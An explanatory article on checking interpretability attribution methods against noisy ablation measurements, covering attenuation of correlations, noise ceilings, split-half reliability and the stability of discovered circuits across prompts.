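# Validating interpretability methods against noisy ablation measurements

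## What is an ablation effect, and why are attribution methods checked against it?

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of it is attribution, which means working out which parts of a model, its input or its training data caused a given behaviour, and how much each contributed. An attribution method gives each part a score for its contribution. Researchers usually test these methods by ablation, in which they remove or replace a part, run the model again, and record how much a chosen measure of the output changes. That change is the part's ablation effect. The measured effects of many parts form the reference measurement, which many papers call the ground truth, and an attribution method does well if its scores agree with the reference.

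The reference is also a measurement and can contain random error. Repeating it with other prompts, another random seed or a newly trained model may give different numbers, which would change the score of every method being tested. A low score can therefore come from a poor method or a noisy reference.

### What receives a score

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort attribution by its target in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Component attribution targets the neurons, layers, or attention heads inside a model. Attention heads are the units of a transformer (the architecture of current language models) that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. To ablate a head, a researcher overwrites its activation (the numbers it computes for a particular input) and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

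In feature attribution, the parts are pieces of the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a language model that reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about the shortest field goal by one of the kickers. Here the parts are the report's sentences, and a sentence counts as influential if deleting it makes the model much less likely to generate the same answer.

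Data attribution deals with a model's training examples. Ablation takes far more work here because a researcher can't simply delete an example's influence from a finished model. They have to remove the example from the training set and train the model again, which is called leave-one-out retraining.

### Why cheap methods need a check

Ablation measures what attribution scores are supposed to express, but it requires one run, or one retraining, per part. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. It is a burden for the several hundred thousand neurons of a model with eight billion parameters, and a training set of 50,000 images would require 50,000 retrainings. The effect of ablating several parts together also need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*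 that a complete causal account of n components would require interventions on every subset of them, or 2ⁿ runs.

Most attribution methods are designed to estimate ablation effects without running a separate ablation for each component. The most common shortcut uses gradients. Suppose a researcher replaces a component's activation *a* with *a* + δ, its activation on another input. The true effect on the output measure M is M(*a* + δ) − M(*a*), and measuring it this way is called activation patching. Attribution patching estimates this effect as the gradient of M at *a*, multiplied by δ. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all components at once.

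The estimate is exact if M changes linearly between *a* and *a* + δ, but in a deep network it often does not. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. They found that in GPT-2, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something, one head had the seventh-largest effect of all heads by activation patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

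The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested them on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The estimates correlated with the measured patching effects at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but at 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone with only the gradient scores would have had no reason to trust one set more than the other. Zhang and Wang propose a warning signal, computed from the curvature of M, for estimates that are likely to be wrong. On one test model, it caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. The signal can help researchers decide which components to ablate, but they still need to run the ablations.

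Attention weights take even less computation to obtain, since the model already produces them. They are appealing as explanations because they measure how strongly a head draws on each earlier position, but their accuracy varies. Earlier work cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues found attention-based attributions accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. In the football example, one head put high weight on the three field-goal distances that the model's answer mentioned, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated passages. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables, describes two heads in the first layer whose attention was equally concentrated. Ablating one had about five times the effect of ablating any other head at any layer, while ablating the other had little effect.

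For training data, the classic shortcut is the influence function, which uses first and second derivatives of the training loss to estimate, without retraining, how the model's parameters would differ if a given example had been left out. The derivation assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so these estimates too need to be compared with the effects of actually removing examples and retraining, at least on a sample.

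### The check, step by step

Suppose a small model has ten attention heads, and a gradient method has scored each one. (The numbers in this example are invented.) In the copying task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth.

The researcher first picks an output measure. A good choice is the log-probability of the correct word, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, measured in nats. On three prompts, the intact model gives the correct word baseline log-probabilities of −0.80, −1.10 and −0.50. With head 6 ablated, the same prompts give −1.05, −1.20 and −0.72. The drops are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.22 nats, and their average, 0.19 nats, is the ablation effect of head 6. A drop of 0.19 nats means that the probability of the correct word has fallen to about 83% of what it was. The researcher repeats this for the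 other nine heads, for a total of eleven runs on each prompt including the baseline, and compares the effects with the attribution scores.

| Head | Ablation effect (nats) | Gradient score | Rank by effect | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 2 | 2 |
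| 7 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 6 | 3 |

A negative effect means that the model did slightly better without the head.

The last step is to correlate the two columns. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two columns order the heads. In this example, Pearson is 0.93 and Spearman is 0.70. Pearson is higher because heads 2 and 6 lie far from the rest and their values match well across the two columns. Without those two heads, it would be 0.39. Spearman is lower because ranking gives each of the eight minor heads as much weight as each of the two major ones.

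The same gap occurs in real models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B and obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60. The 20 highest-scoring heads under each method overlapped by 95%, so the lower Spearman correlation matters only if someone needs the order of the remaining heads.

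The copying task comes from Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026). Huang ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts to identify the important heads and another 100 to test them. The experiment also shows why log-probability is a better measure than accuracy, because it can change when accuracy doesn't. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so ablating a head could make it much less confident without making any answer wrong. On a control task of simple additions it got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

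### What to put in place of a part, and how to turn effects into a score

The example did not specify what the ablated head outputs. The simplest choice is zero. Another is the head's mean output over a set of prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both, taking the means from prompts of the opposite experimental condition. The researcher can also insert the head's activation from one particular other input, as in activation patching. Many papers use the word "ablation" only for zeros and means, but in its broad sense it covers all three, and the logic of the check is the same for each.

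One of two common ways to score a method against ablation effects is the correlation used in the worked example. In a variant called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), researchers ablate random groups of parts instead of single parts, predict each group's effect by summing the method's scores for its members, and take the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured outcomes. Researchers first used LDS for training data, retraining a model on each random subset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply it to the sentences and words of a prompt.

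The other way is to test a selection. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, on some researcher's claim, carries out a behaviour. To measure its faithfulness, one keeps the circuit, ablates everything outside it, and asks how much of the behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues use the formula

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none),

where m is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, m_all its value in the intact model and m_none its value with every component replaced. If the intact model has a margin of 3, the fully ablated model −1 and the circuit alone 2, faithfulness is 3/4. An attribution method earns its score by choosing the circuit: the highest-scoring components go in first, and the benchmark averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. These numbers need a yardstick of their own. On that benchmark,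 as Arora and colleagues note, a random ordering of components already collects about 0.25, because very large circuits work whatever the order. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, when the circuit alone has a larger margin than the whole model.

Both scores rest on ablations, so an error in the ablations enters both.

### Noise, bias and the quantity in question

Errors in a reference measurement come in two sorts. Noise is variation that would average out over independent repeats. Bias stays however often one repeats the measurement. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) has an example of bias from heart ultrasound, where filling a region with zeros leaves a black patch to which the model may respond in its own right. Noise has several sources:

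- Sampled prompts: a researcher tests on 100 prompts out of the many possible ones, and the average effect depends on which 100 they are.
- Sampled text: when a model writes by drawing each word at random, the same ablation can lead to a different text on every run.
- Random replacement values: some procedures draw the replacement at random, for example by adding random noise to the representation of the input, and the effect depends on the draw.
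- Retraining seeds: a seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, and two seeds give two somewhat different models from the same data.
- Nondeterministic servers: a model behind a commercial interface can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups the requests it is handling.

Whether a given source matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about. More data reduces only estimation error, so the researcher should first decide which quantity to measure.

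The average drop of 0.19 nats from ablating head 6 is exact for those three prompts, because a deterministic model gives the same result every time. When Huang reran the whole GPT-2 experiment, the result files matched the originals byte for byte, apart from the time stamp. But few people care about only those three prompts. As a measure of how much head 6 contributes to copying four-word sequences in general, 0.19 nats is an estimate from a sample of three. The drops of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.22 have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the standard error of their mean is 0.08/√3, or roughly 0.05 nats.

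*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) formalises the difference between a component's effect on a single input and its effect on a behaviour. For one input and one fixed replacement, the effect is a number that anyone can compute exactly. A behaviour is a whole distribution of inputs and replacements, so the component's effect on it is the expected value of that number over the distribution. An average over any finite set of prompts only estimates this value.

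If the other heads vary from prompt to prompt about as much as head 6 does, three prompts are too few to tell whether head 7, at 0.05, matters more than head 10, at 0.03. Their order might be reversed on another three prompts, which would change the Spearman correlation of 0.70 even though the gradient scores stayed the same. Similarly, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found a lower correlation between attribution scores and ablation effects across all the words of a text, and suggests this is because most words have small scores and noise affects those more. With noise like this, even a perfect method would have a correlation below 1. The highest correlation it could be expected to reach is the noise ceiling.

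Similar choices arise for text and for training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold fixed an answer that the model has already written and measure how its probability changes, which avoids the randomness of sampling. Measuring how the model tends to answer requires sampling many answers and accepting the noise. With training data, the question may concern one particular trained model or the models that a training procedure tends to produce. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) tested whether removing one direction from each head's output helps a small language model learn. They trained the modified and unmodified versions from the same eight seeds and compared them seed by seed. Testing a single pair of models on thousands more prompts would have measured that pair very precisely, but would not have shown how much of the difference came from the seed.

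## How does noise in the reference change the score a method gets?

The larger the noise is compared with the real differences between components, the more it lowers a method's correlation with the measured effects.

### Why noise pulls a correlation towards zero

Write the measured effect of component *i* as

yᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ,

where tᵢ is the true effect (the average over unlimited repeats) and eᵢ is the error. A repeat can be another prompt, another sampled text or another retrained model, depending on where the noise comes from. If a single repeat has noise variance σₑ², the average of R independent repeats has noise variance σₑ²/R. Let σₜ² be the variance of the true effects across components. The noise-to-signal ratio is then λ = σₑ²/σₜ².

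The Pearson correlation is the covariance of scores and effects divided by the product of their standard deviations. Noise that has nothing to do with the scores leaves the covariance unchanged on average, since it raises the effect of a high-scoring component as often as it lowers it. But it increases the variance of the measured effects from σₜ² to σₜ² + σₑ²/R. The numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, so

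expected correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Statisticians call this shrinking attenuation. Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Revelle (2014) recounts in *Charles Spearman* that Spearman used it the same year to argue that simple mental tests correlated weakly with school performance largely because the measurements were poor. Spearman (1910) wrote that correcting for attenuation had "met with much opposition", and replied that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently the two things happened to be measured.

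This table gives the correlation that a perfect method, with a true correlation of 1, can expect.

| Noise-to-signal ratio of one repeat | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Noise in the reference lowers an imperfect method's correlation by the same proportion as a perfect method's. With a ratio of 1 and a single repeat, a true correlation of 0.60 is measured as 0.42.

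Testing more components does not by itself close the gap between the observed and the true correlation. It only makes the observed correlation settle more precisely on the wrong value. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the same point about adding observations. Pospisil and Bair (2021) show it by simulation in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*. They simulated a neuron's responses to 362 stimuli, with four repeats of each and a noise-to-signal ratio of 2, and scored a model that matched the neuron's true responses perfectly. Its squared correlation with the measured responses averaged 0.67, as the formula 1/(1 + 2/4) predicts. More repeats brought the uncorrected score closer to the truth, but more stimuli did not.

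### When the attribution scores are noisy too

Many attribution methods have randomness of their own. Some average gradients over sampled prompts, and others use random projections to save memory. If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores from one run of the method, and the researcher averages E runs, the formula gains a second factor:

expected correlation = true correlation / √((1 + λ/R)(1 + c/E)).

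If λ/R and c/E are both 1, a method that would be perfect without noise scores 0.50.

The formula is often easier to use with reliabilities. The reliability of a set of measurements is the share of their variance that is reproducible, which for the ablation effects is 1/(1 + λ/R). Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, a note for people who analyse test scores, gives this version, which estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

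*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how much irrelevant context in the prompt changes a language model's answers to each question, with 20 trials per condition. The changes were almost uncorrelated between models, which could have been because 20 trials were too few. Noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, this factor was at least 0.75 for every pair of models. A true correlation of 0.30 would therefore have shown up as at least 0.22, so noise could not account for values near zero.

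Whether to correct for noise in the attribution scores depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who will run the method once should correct only for noise in the reference, because the method's own noise makes its scores worse in use. Correcting for both estimates how well the method would do with unlimited averaging. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) keep the two corrections separate in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, where the reference comes from retrained models. They hold the attribution scores fixed while they remove the effect of retraining noise, and then forecast the method's score with more runs. With c = 1, for example, a method that scores 0.50 when averaged over two runs should score about 0.58 when averaged over ten.

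### Estimating the ceiling from repeats

A method that reproduces the true effects exactly has a correlation of 1/√(1 + λ/R) with the measured effects, and no method can do better. This noise ceiling equals the square root of the reliability. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* proves that the ceiling holds for any model. A model's covariance with the measurements depends only on their reproducible part, so its correlation with them is highest when its predictions are a rescaled copy of that part.

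The true effects are unknown, so a researcher has to estimate the reliability. The direct way uses the scatter between repeats:

1. For each component, compute the variance of its effect across repeats, and average these variances over components.
2. Divide by R to get the noise variance of the averaged effects.
3. Compute the variance of the averaged effects across components.
4. Subtract the noise variance to estimate the variance of the true effects, and divide the result by the variance from step 3.

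In the invented example of ten attention heads, the three drops for head 6 had a variance of 0.0063, so their mean has a noise variance of 0.0021. The variance of the ten measured effects is 0.0173, so if the other heads are equally noisy, the true effects have a variance of 0.0152. The reliability is then 0.0152/0.0173, or 0.88, and the ceiling on the correlation is its square root, 0.94. The gradient method had a Pearson correlation of 0.93, and noise in the ablations could account for almost all of the gap between that and 1. The noise estimate is crude, though, because it comes from one head and three prompts.

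### Estimating the ceiling from two halves

The other common way is to split the repeats at random into two halves, compute every component's effect in each half, and correlate the two sets of effects to get the split-half reliability. Because both halves are noisy, this correlation is lower than the correlation between either half and the true effects, and it estimates the reliability rather than its square root.

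This reliability belongs to a measurement with half the data, so it is too low for the full measurement. Halving the repeats doubles the noise variance. If u is the noise variance of the full measurement relative to the variance of the true effects, the two reliabilities are

r_half = 1/(1 + 2u) and r_full = 1/(1 + u).

Solving the equation on the left for u and inserting it on the right gives

r_full = 2·r_half / (1 + r_half).

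This is the Spearman–Brown formula for doubled data, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 for mental tests. If the two halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the full data is 1.20/1.60 = 0.75, and the ceiling on the correlation is √0.75 = 0.87.

For k times as much data, the formula becomes

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

which helps in planning an experiment. A researcher with a reliability of 0.75 who wants 0.90, and so a ceiling of 0.95, needs three times as many prompts.

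The correlation between two halves of a group of raters depends on how the group is split, so researchers average over many random splits. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used ratings from 25 people of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They split the raters 20 times into groups of 12 and 13 and correlated the groups' mean ratings. They averaged the correlations using Fisher's z-transformation, which makes their distribution more symmetric. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all 25 raters' mean ratings, and took the square root to get the ceiling. Several image models trained to predict the ratings reached about 80% of this ceiling. The models' predictions also varied between training runs, so Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten versions of each model and used the mean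 correlation over all 45 pairs as the reliability of its predictions. This estimate needs no Spearman–Brown correction, because each version is a complete repeat and not half of one.

Basavaraj and Kumar leave out the split-half step-up when they correct correlations computed on both halves together. This makes the divisor too small and the corrected correlation too large, so they treat the corrected values only as a diagnostic.

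### Correlation and explained variance have different ceilings

Some researchers report the correlation r, and others report r², the share of the variance in the measured effects that the method explains. The ceiling on r is the square root of the reliability, and the ceiling on r² is the reliability. If two halves of the ablation data correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the full data is 0.75, so the ceilings are 0.87 for r and 0.75 for r².

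Suppose a method has a correlation of 0.70 with this reference, which has a reliability of 0.75. Dividing 0.70 by 0.87, the square root of the reliability, gives 0.81, the estimated correlation with the true effects. Equivalently, the method explains 0.49 of the variance in the reference out of a possible 0.75, or 65%. Dividing 0.70 by the reliability itself gives 0.93, which makes the method look much closer to perfect than it is.

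Pospisil and Bair found an error of this size in an estimator that neuroscientists had used, which normalises r² by a stepped-up split-half correlation. When a simulated model's true r² was 0.5, the estimator returned 1.04 on average. This fits the mistake just described. The reliability in that simulation was about 0.5 and the uncorrected r² averaged 0.25, so dividing r² by the reliability recovers the true value. Dividing the correlation by the reliability and then squaring divides 0.25 by 0.25 instead, which gives about 1.

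### The ceiling depends on which components are tested

Reliability depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of the true effects, so it changes with the choice of components even if every measurement is equally precise. The table uses the ten heads to show how much it changes, assuming that all of them are as noisy as head 6.

| Heads tested | Variance of measured effects | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
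|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two largest and two smallest effects (2, 6, 8, 3) | 0.0423 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| All ten | 0.0173 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| All except heads 2 and 6 | 0.0022 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.7 |

All three rows use the same prompts, ablations and gradient scores. Testing every neuron in a large model is closer to the bottom row, since most neurons have effects near zero.

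The spread of the effects also matters when the reference has no noise. A method that makes errors of a fixed size ranks widely separated effects well and nearly equal effects badly, so its true correlation falls when the range is narrow. Psychologists call this restriction of range, and Spearman's 1904 paper discussed it. Dividing by the ceiling does not correct for it, so a corrected correlation for the top 20 heads still measures something different from one for all 144.

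Both choices of components are valid, but a correlation means little unless the reader knows the range of effects behind it. Picking the extreme components is also risky if the researcher identifies them with the same noisy measurement used for scoring. Some will look extreme only because of measurement error, which makes the spread and the reliability seem larger than they are. Measuring the chosen components again on new prompts, as Huang did, avoids this.

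The signal-to-noise ratio of brain recordings also depends on the choice of stimuli. Pospisil and Bair compared electrode recordings from the visual cortex of mice that were shown two sets of images, gratings and natural scenes. The median ratio of signal variance to noise variance was 0.12 for one set and 0.19 for the other.

### What the correction assumes

The formula holds only if the noise in the reference is independent of the attribution scores. If a researcher computes gradients and ablation effects on the same 100 prompts, an unusual prompt can push both in the same direction, and the correlation can be higher than the formula allows. Vary and colleagues keep the two independent by using different random seeds for the attribution method and the retraining, which they note is always possible.

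The repeats must also be independent. If both halves of a prompt set come from the same few templates, they share the templates' peculiarities, which raise the split-half correlation as if they were signal. The ceiling is then too high for any claim about prompts in general, and a good method looks worse than it is. Spearman–Brown also assumes that each repeat measures the same true effect with the same amount of noise, which fails if one half contains mostly easy prompts and the other mostly hard ones. None of these estimates can detect bias, because bias is the same in every repeat.

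Averaging the noise variance over components is safe only if the components are about equally noisy. Important heads may well vary more from prompt to prompt than unimportant ones. If so, the bottom row of the table is too pessimistic, because it gives the unimportant heads the noise of an important one.

Finally, the derivation is for the Pearson correlation. Ranking is not a linear operation, so the formula does not carry over exactly to the Spearman correlation. Vary and colleagues correct the Pearson correlation and then convert it:

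Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2).

The conversion from Pearson to Spearman correlation is exact when the true values of the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution. Across 220 settings with retrained models, the average discrepancy between predicted and actual values stayed below 0.006. The conversion is much less accurate when a few components have large effects and the rest have almost none. For the ten heads, it converts a Pearson correlation of 0.93 to a Spearman correlation of 0.92, but the actual Spearman correlation was 0.70. For the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, it converts 0.983 to 0.98, but the actual value was 0.60. A researcher who reports Spearman correlations for attention heads would do better to simulate the ceiling by adding noise of the estimated size to plausible true effects and ranking the results.

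### When the reliability is low

The bottom row of the table has a corrected correlation of 1.7, but a real correlation can't exceed 1. The measured effects of the eight minor heads have a variance of 0.0022, and the estimated noise variance is 0.0021. The estimate of the true variance is the small difference between them, so a small error in either number changes it by a large factor. If the standard deviation of the noise on one prompt had been 0.082 nats instead of 0.079, the estimated variance of the true effects would have been negative and the ceiling would have been undefined.

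Split halves have the same weakness. A split-half correlation of 0.05 gives a ceiling of 0.31, and one of 0.10 gives a ceiling of 0.43. Correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.81 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, although a few hundred components are too few to distinguish 0.05 from 0.10. If the split-half correlation is negative, the ceiling is undefined because it would be the square root of a negative number.

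Even with a good split-half correlation, the ceiling is quite uncertain. If 144 heads give a correlation of 0.60, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.70, which puts the ceiling between 0.81 and 0.91. With ten heads and the same correlation, the interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.89. Averaging over many random splits removes the uncertainty from choosing a single split, but not the uncertainty from having few heads.

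Corrected values can exceed 1 even when every assumption holds, so a single value slightly above 1 need not indicate a problem. In Pospisil and Bair's simulation of a perfect model, the corrected r² exceeded 1 about half the time, and capping those values at 1 would have pulled the average below the true value. Averaging corrected scores over tasks before capping avoids this bias. Schumacker instead takes values above 1 as a sign that the measurement error is not random, and advises reporting them as 1.0. Vary and colleagues limit their corrected correlation to the range from −1 to 1, and return 0 when the estimated variance of the true effects is zero or negative. That 0 marks a failed estimate and should not be read as evidence that the method has no relation to the true effects.

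A corrected score can also look normal and still be uninformative. Pospisil and Bair fitted a simple curve to the responses of real neurons and computed a corrected r² for each, with a confidence interval. One neuron with very little signal had a corrected r² of 1.81 and an interval from 0.3 to 1. Another had an unremarkable 0.59, but its interval covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

The standard bootstrap, which resamples the repeats of each measurement with replacement, can give poor confidence intervals. In Pospisil and Bair's simulations with 40 stimuli and four repeats, its intervals almost always lay entirely below the true r² of 0.91. Resampling noisy data behaves like adding more noise, so the resampled scores shrink further towards zero. Pospisil and Bair instead simulated data for many possible true values of r², using the estimated signal and noise, and built the interval from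 the values that could plausibly have produced the observed score.

Schumacker also lists cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, who wrote in 1996 that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are unsuited to hypothesis tests and do not replace precise measurement. For ablations, the easiest remedy is often to run more prompts. In the example of the eight minor heads, going from three prompts to 100 would raise the reliability from 0.05 to about 0.64 and the ceiling from 0.23 to 0.80.

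## How noisy are ablation effects measured inside a model?

Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom report uncertainty for the circuits they find. In studies that repeat their measurements, reliability ranges from about 0.4 to 0.98, depending on the model, the size of the effects and the number of prompts or random draws used to measure each effect.

### Attention heads measured on two sets of documents

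Basavaraj and Kumar measured the effect of the same edit twice, on separate documents. At each position in a text, an attention head outputs a weighted mix of value vectors from the positions it attends to, including the current one. The edit removes only the part of this output that points in the same direction as the current position's value vector, so it is smaller than ablating the whole head. They applied it to one head at a time in a trained model and recorded the change in loss. They wanted to know whether a structural statistic, the cosine similarity between a head's output and the current position's value vector, predicts how much the edit changes the loss.

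Each half of the data had 64 documents of 128 tokens each (words or pieces of words). The reliability in the table is the Spearman correlation, across heads, between the effects measured on the two halves. Pythia is a family of open language models of different sizes.

| Model | Heads | Documents per half | Split-half reliability of the effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 64 | 0.80 | reliable |
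| Pythia-160M | 144 | 64 | 0.42 | attenuated |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 64 | 0.53 | attenuated |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 32 | 0.67 | reliable |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 32 | 0.63 | reliable |

The structural statistic had a reliability above 0.99 in the first three models and about 0.97 or more in the other two, so almost all the noise came from the edit's effect on the loss. This is probably because the effect is a small difference between two nearly equal losses, while the cosine similarity is computed directly from the activations.

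Basavaraj and Kumar classify an effect solely by its reliability, calling it reliable from 0.6 upwards, attenuated from 0.3 to 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. A low correlation with an unresolvable effect is not evidence that there is no relationship. The cut-offs are conventions, and they apply to reliability measured on half of the data. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.3 on each half means 0.46 on the whole, so a perfect predictor could still have a correlation of 0.68. The classifications are also uncertain. With 144 heads, the 95% interval around Pythia-160M's reliability of 0.42 runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.55, which includes the lower cut-off.

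GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are about the same size and have the same number of heads, but their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.42, respectively. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference, and Basavaraj and Kumar do not claim a trend with scale.

The paper's correction for noise omits the Spearman–Brown step. For Pythia-160M, the correction divides the correlation between the statistic and the effect, 0.149, by 0.645, the square root of the product of the two half-data reliabilities, and gives 0.23. Including the step raises the reliability of the effect from 0.42 to 0.59 and the divisor to about 0.77, which lowers the corrected correlation to about 0.19. These last three figures are not in the paper but are recalculated from its published numbers. The same recalculation lowers GPT-2's corrected correlation from 0.52 to 0.49. With or without the step, the statistic predicts the effect moderately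 well in GPT-2 and poorly in Pythia-160M.

Knowing the reliability of the measured effects helps most when a correlation is near zero. In Pythia-2.8B, the correlation between the statistic and the effect was 0.003. With the Spearman–Brown correction, noise limits the highest observable correlation to about 0.87, so across 1,024 heads it could not plausibly have hidden a true correlation of 0.30.

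The correction matters less than some choices in the experiment. Basavaraj and Kumar also tested a version of the statistic that subtracts the similarity to value vectors at earlier positions. In Pythia-160M, its correlation with the effect was 0.487 in an early run and 0.189 in the final one. Between the runs they changed the text length and how they combined the two halves, among other things, and they could not tell how much each change contributed.

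### How much circuits change when the prompts change

Most methods for finding circuits score every edge (a connection between two components), average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Noise in the averages can therefore change which edges the circuit contains. Researchers compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges.

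Méloux and colleagues first patched every edge of GPT-2 small on one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging shrinks this variation quickly. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of a tenth of the mean, which is precise enough to recognise an edge with a large effect. But many edges have nearly equal averages close to the cut-off, so small errors determine which of them enter the circuit.

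Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the same prompts and ran the whole circuit discovery procedure on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: naming the person who receives something, choosing a singular or plural verb, and completing a range of years with a later year. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

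| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that individual edges vary with sampling but the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts are reworded. The rows are hard to compare, though. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, on which the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had errors above 0.7, so the last row averages over easier tasks. Sampling noise also can't explain why bootstrap samples agree less than new datasets, because two new datasets of the same size should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples. Some circuits were tiny (those for the instruction-tuned Llama had 3 to 33 edges), and swapping one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the index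 to 0.75.

Larger circuits also change when the prompts change. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, kept the top 5% of edges and compared circuits from two separate halves of a prompt set. The Jaccard index was 0.58, compared with 0.026 for two random sets of that size. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, found 65–70% overlap between halves for circuits of 200 edges, compared with less than 5% by chance. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reran circuit discovery many times for each class of image, and 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. It seems common for a circuit to have a stable core of edges, while its other edges depend on the sample.

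### When rewording is more than noise

The effect of rewording depends on how much of the prompt changes. The grading study changed the instruction from a question about how acceptable a sentence is to a request to rate its acceptability, but kept the labels around the sentence. On one task, the old and new circuits overlapped by 74.9%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling did.

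*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found much larger differences between templates, the sentence patterns used to generate prompts. The study identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For GPT-2 small on the verb task, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found that circuits for single prompts cluster by template, and that two closely related templates in Gemma-2 2B shared only part of their signal paths.

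If templates engage different circuits, more prompts will make the averaged scores more precise, but the average may not describe what the model does on any one template. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list all the ways to phrase the task. They found that models trained to have few nonzero weights also used different circuits for different templates.

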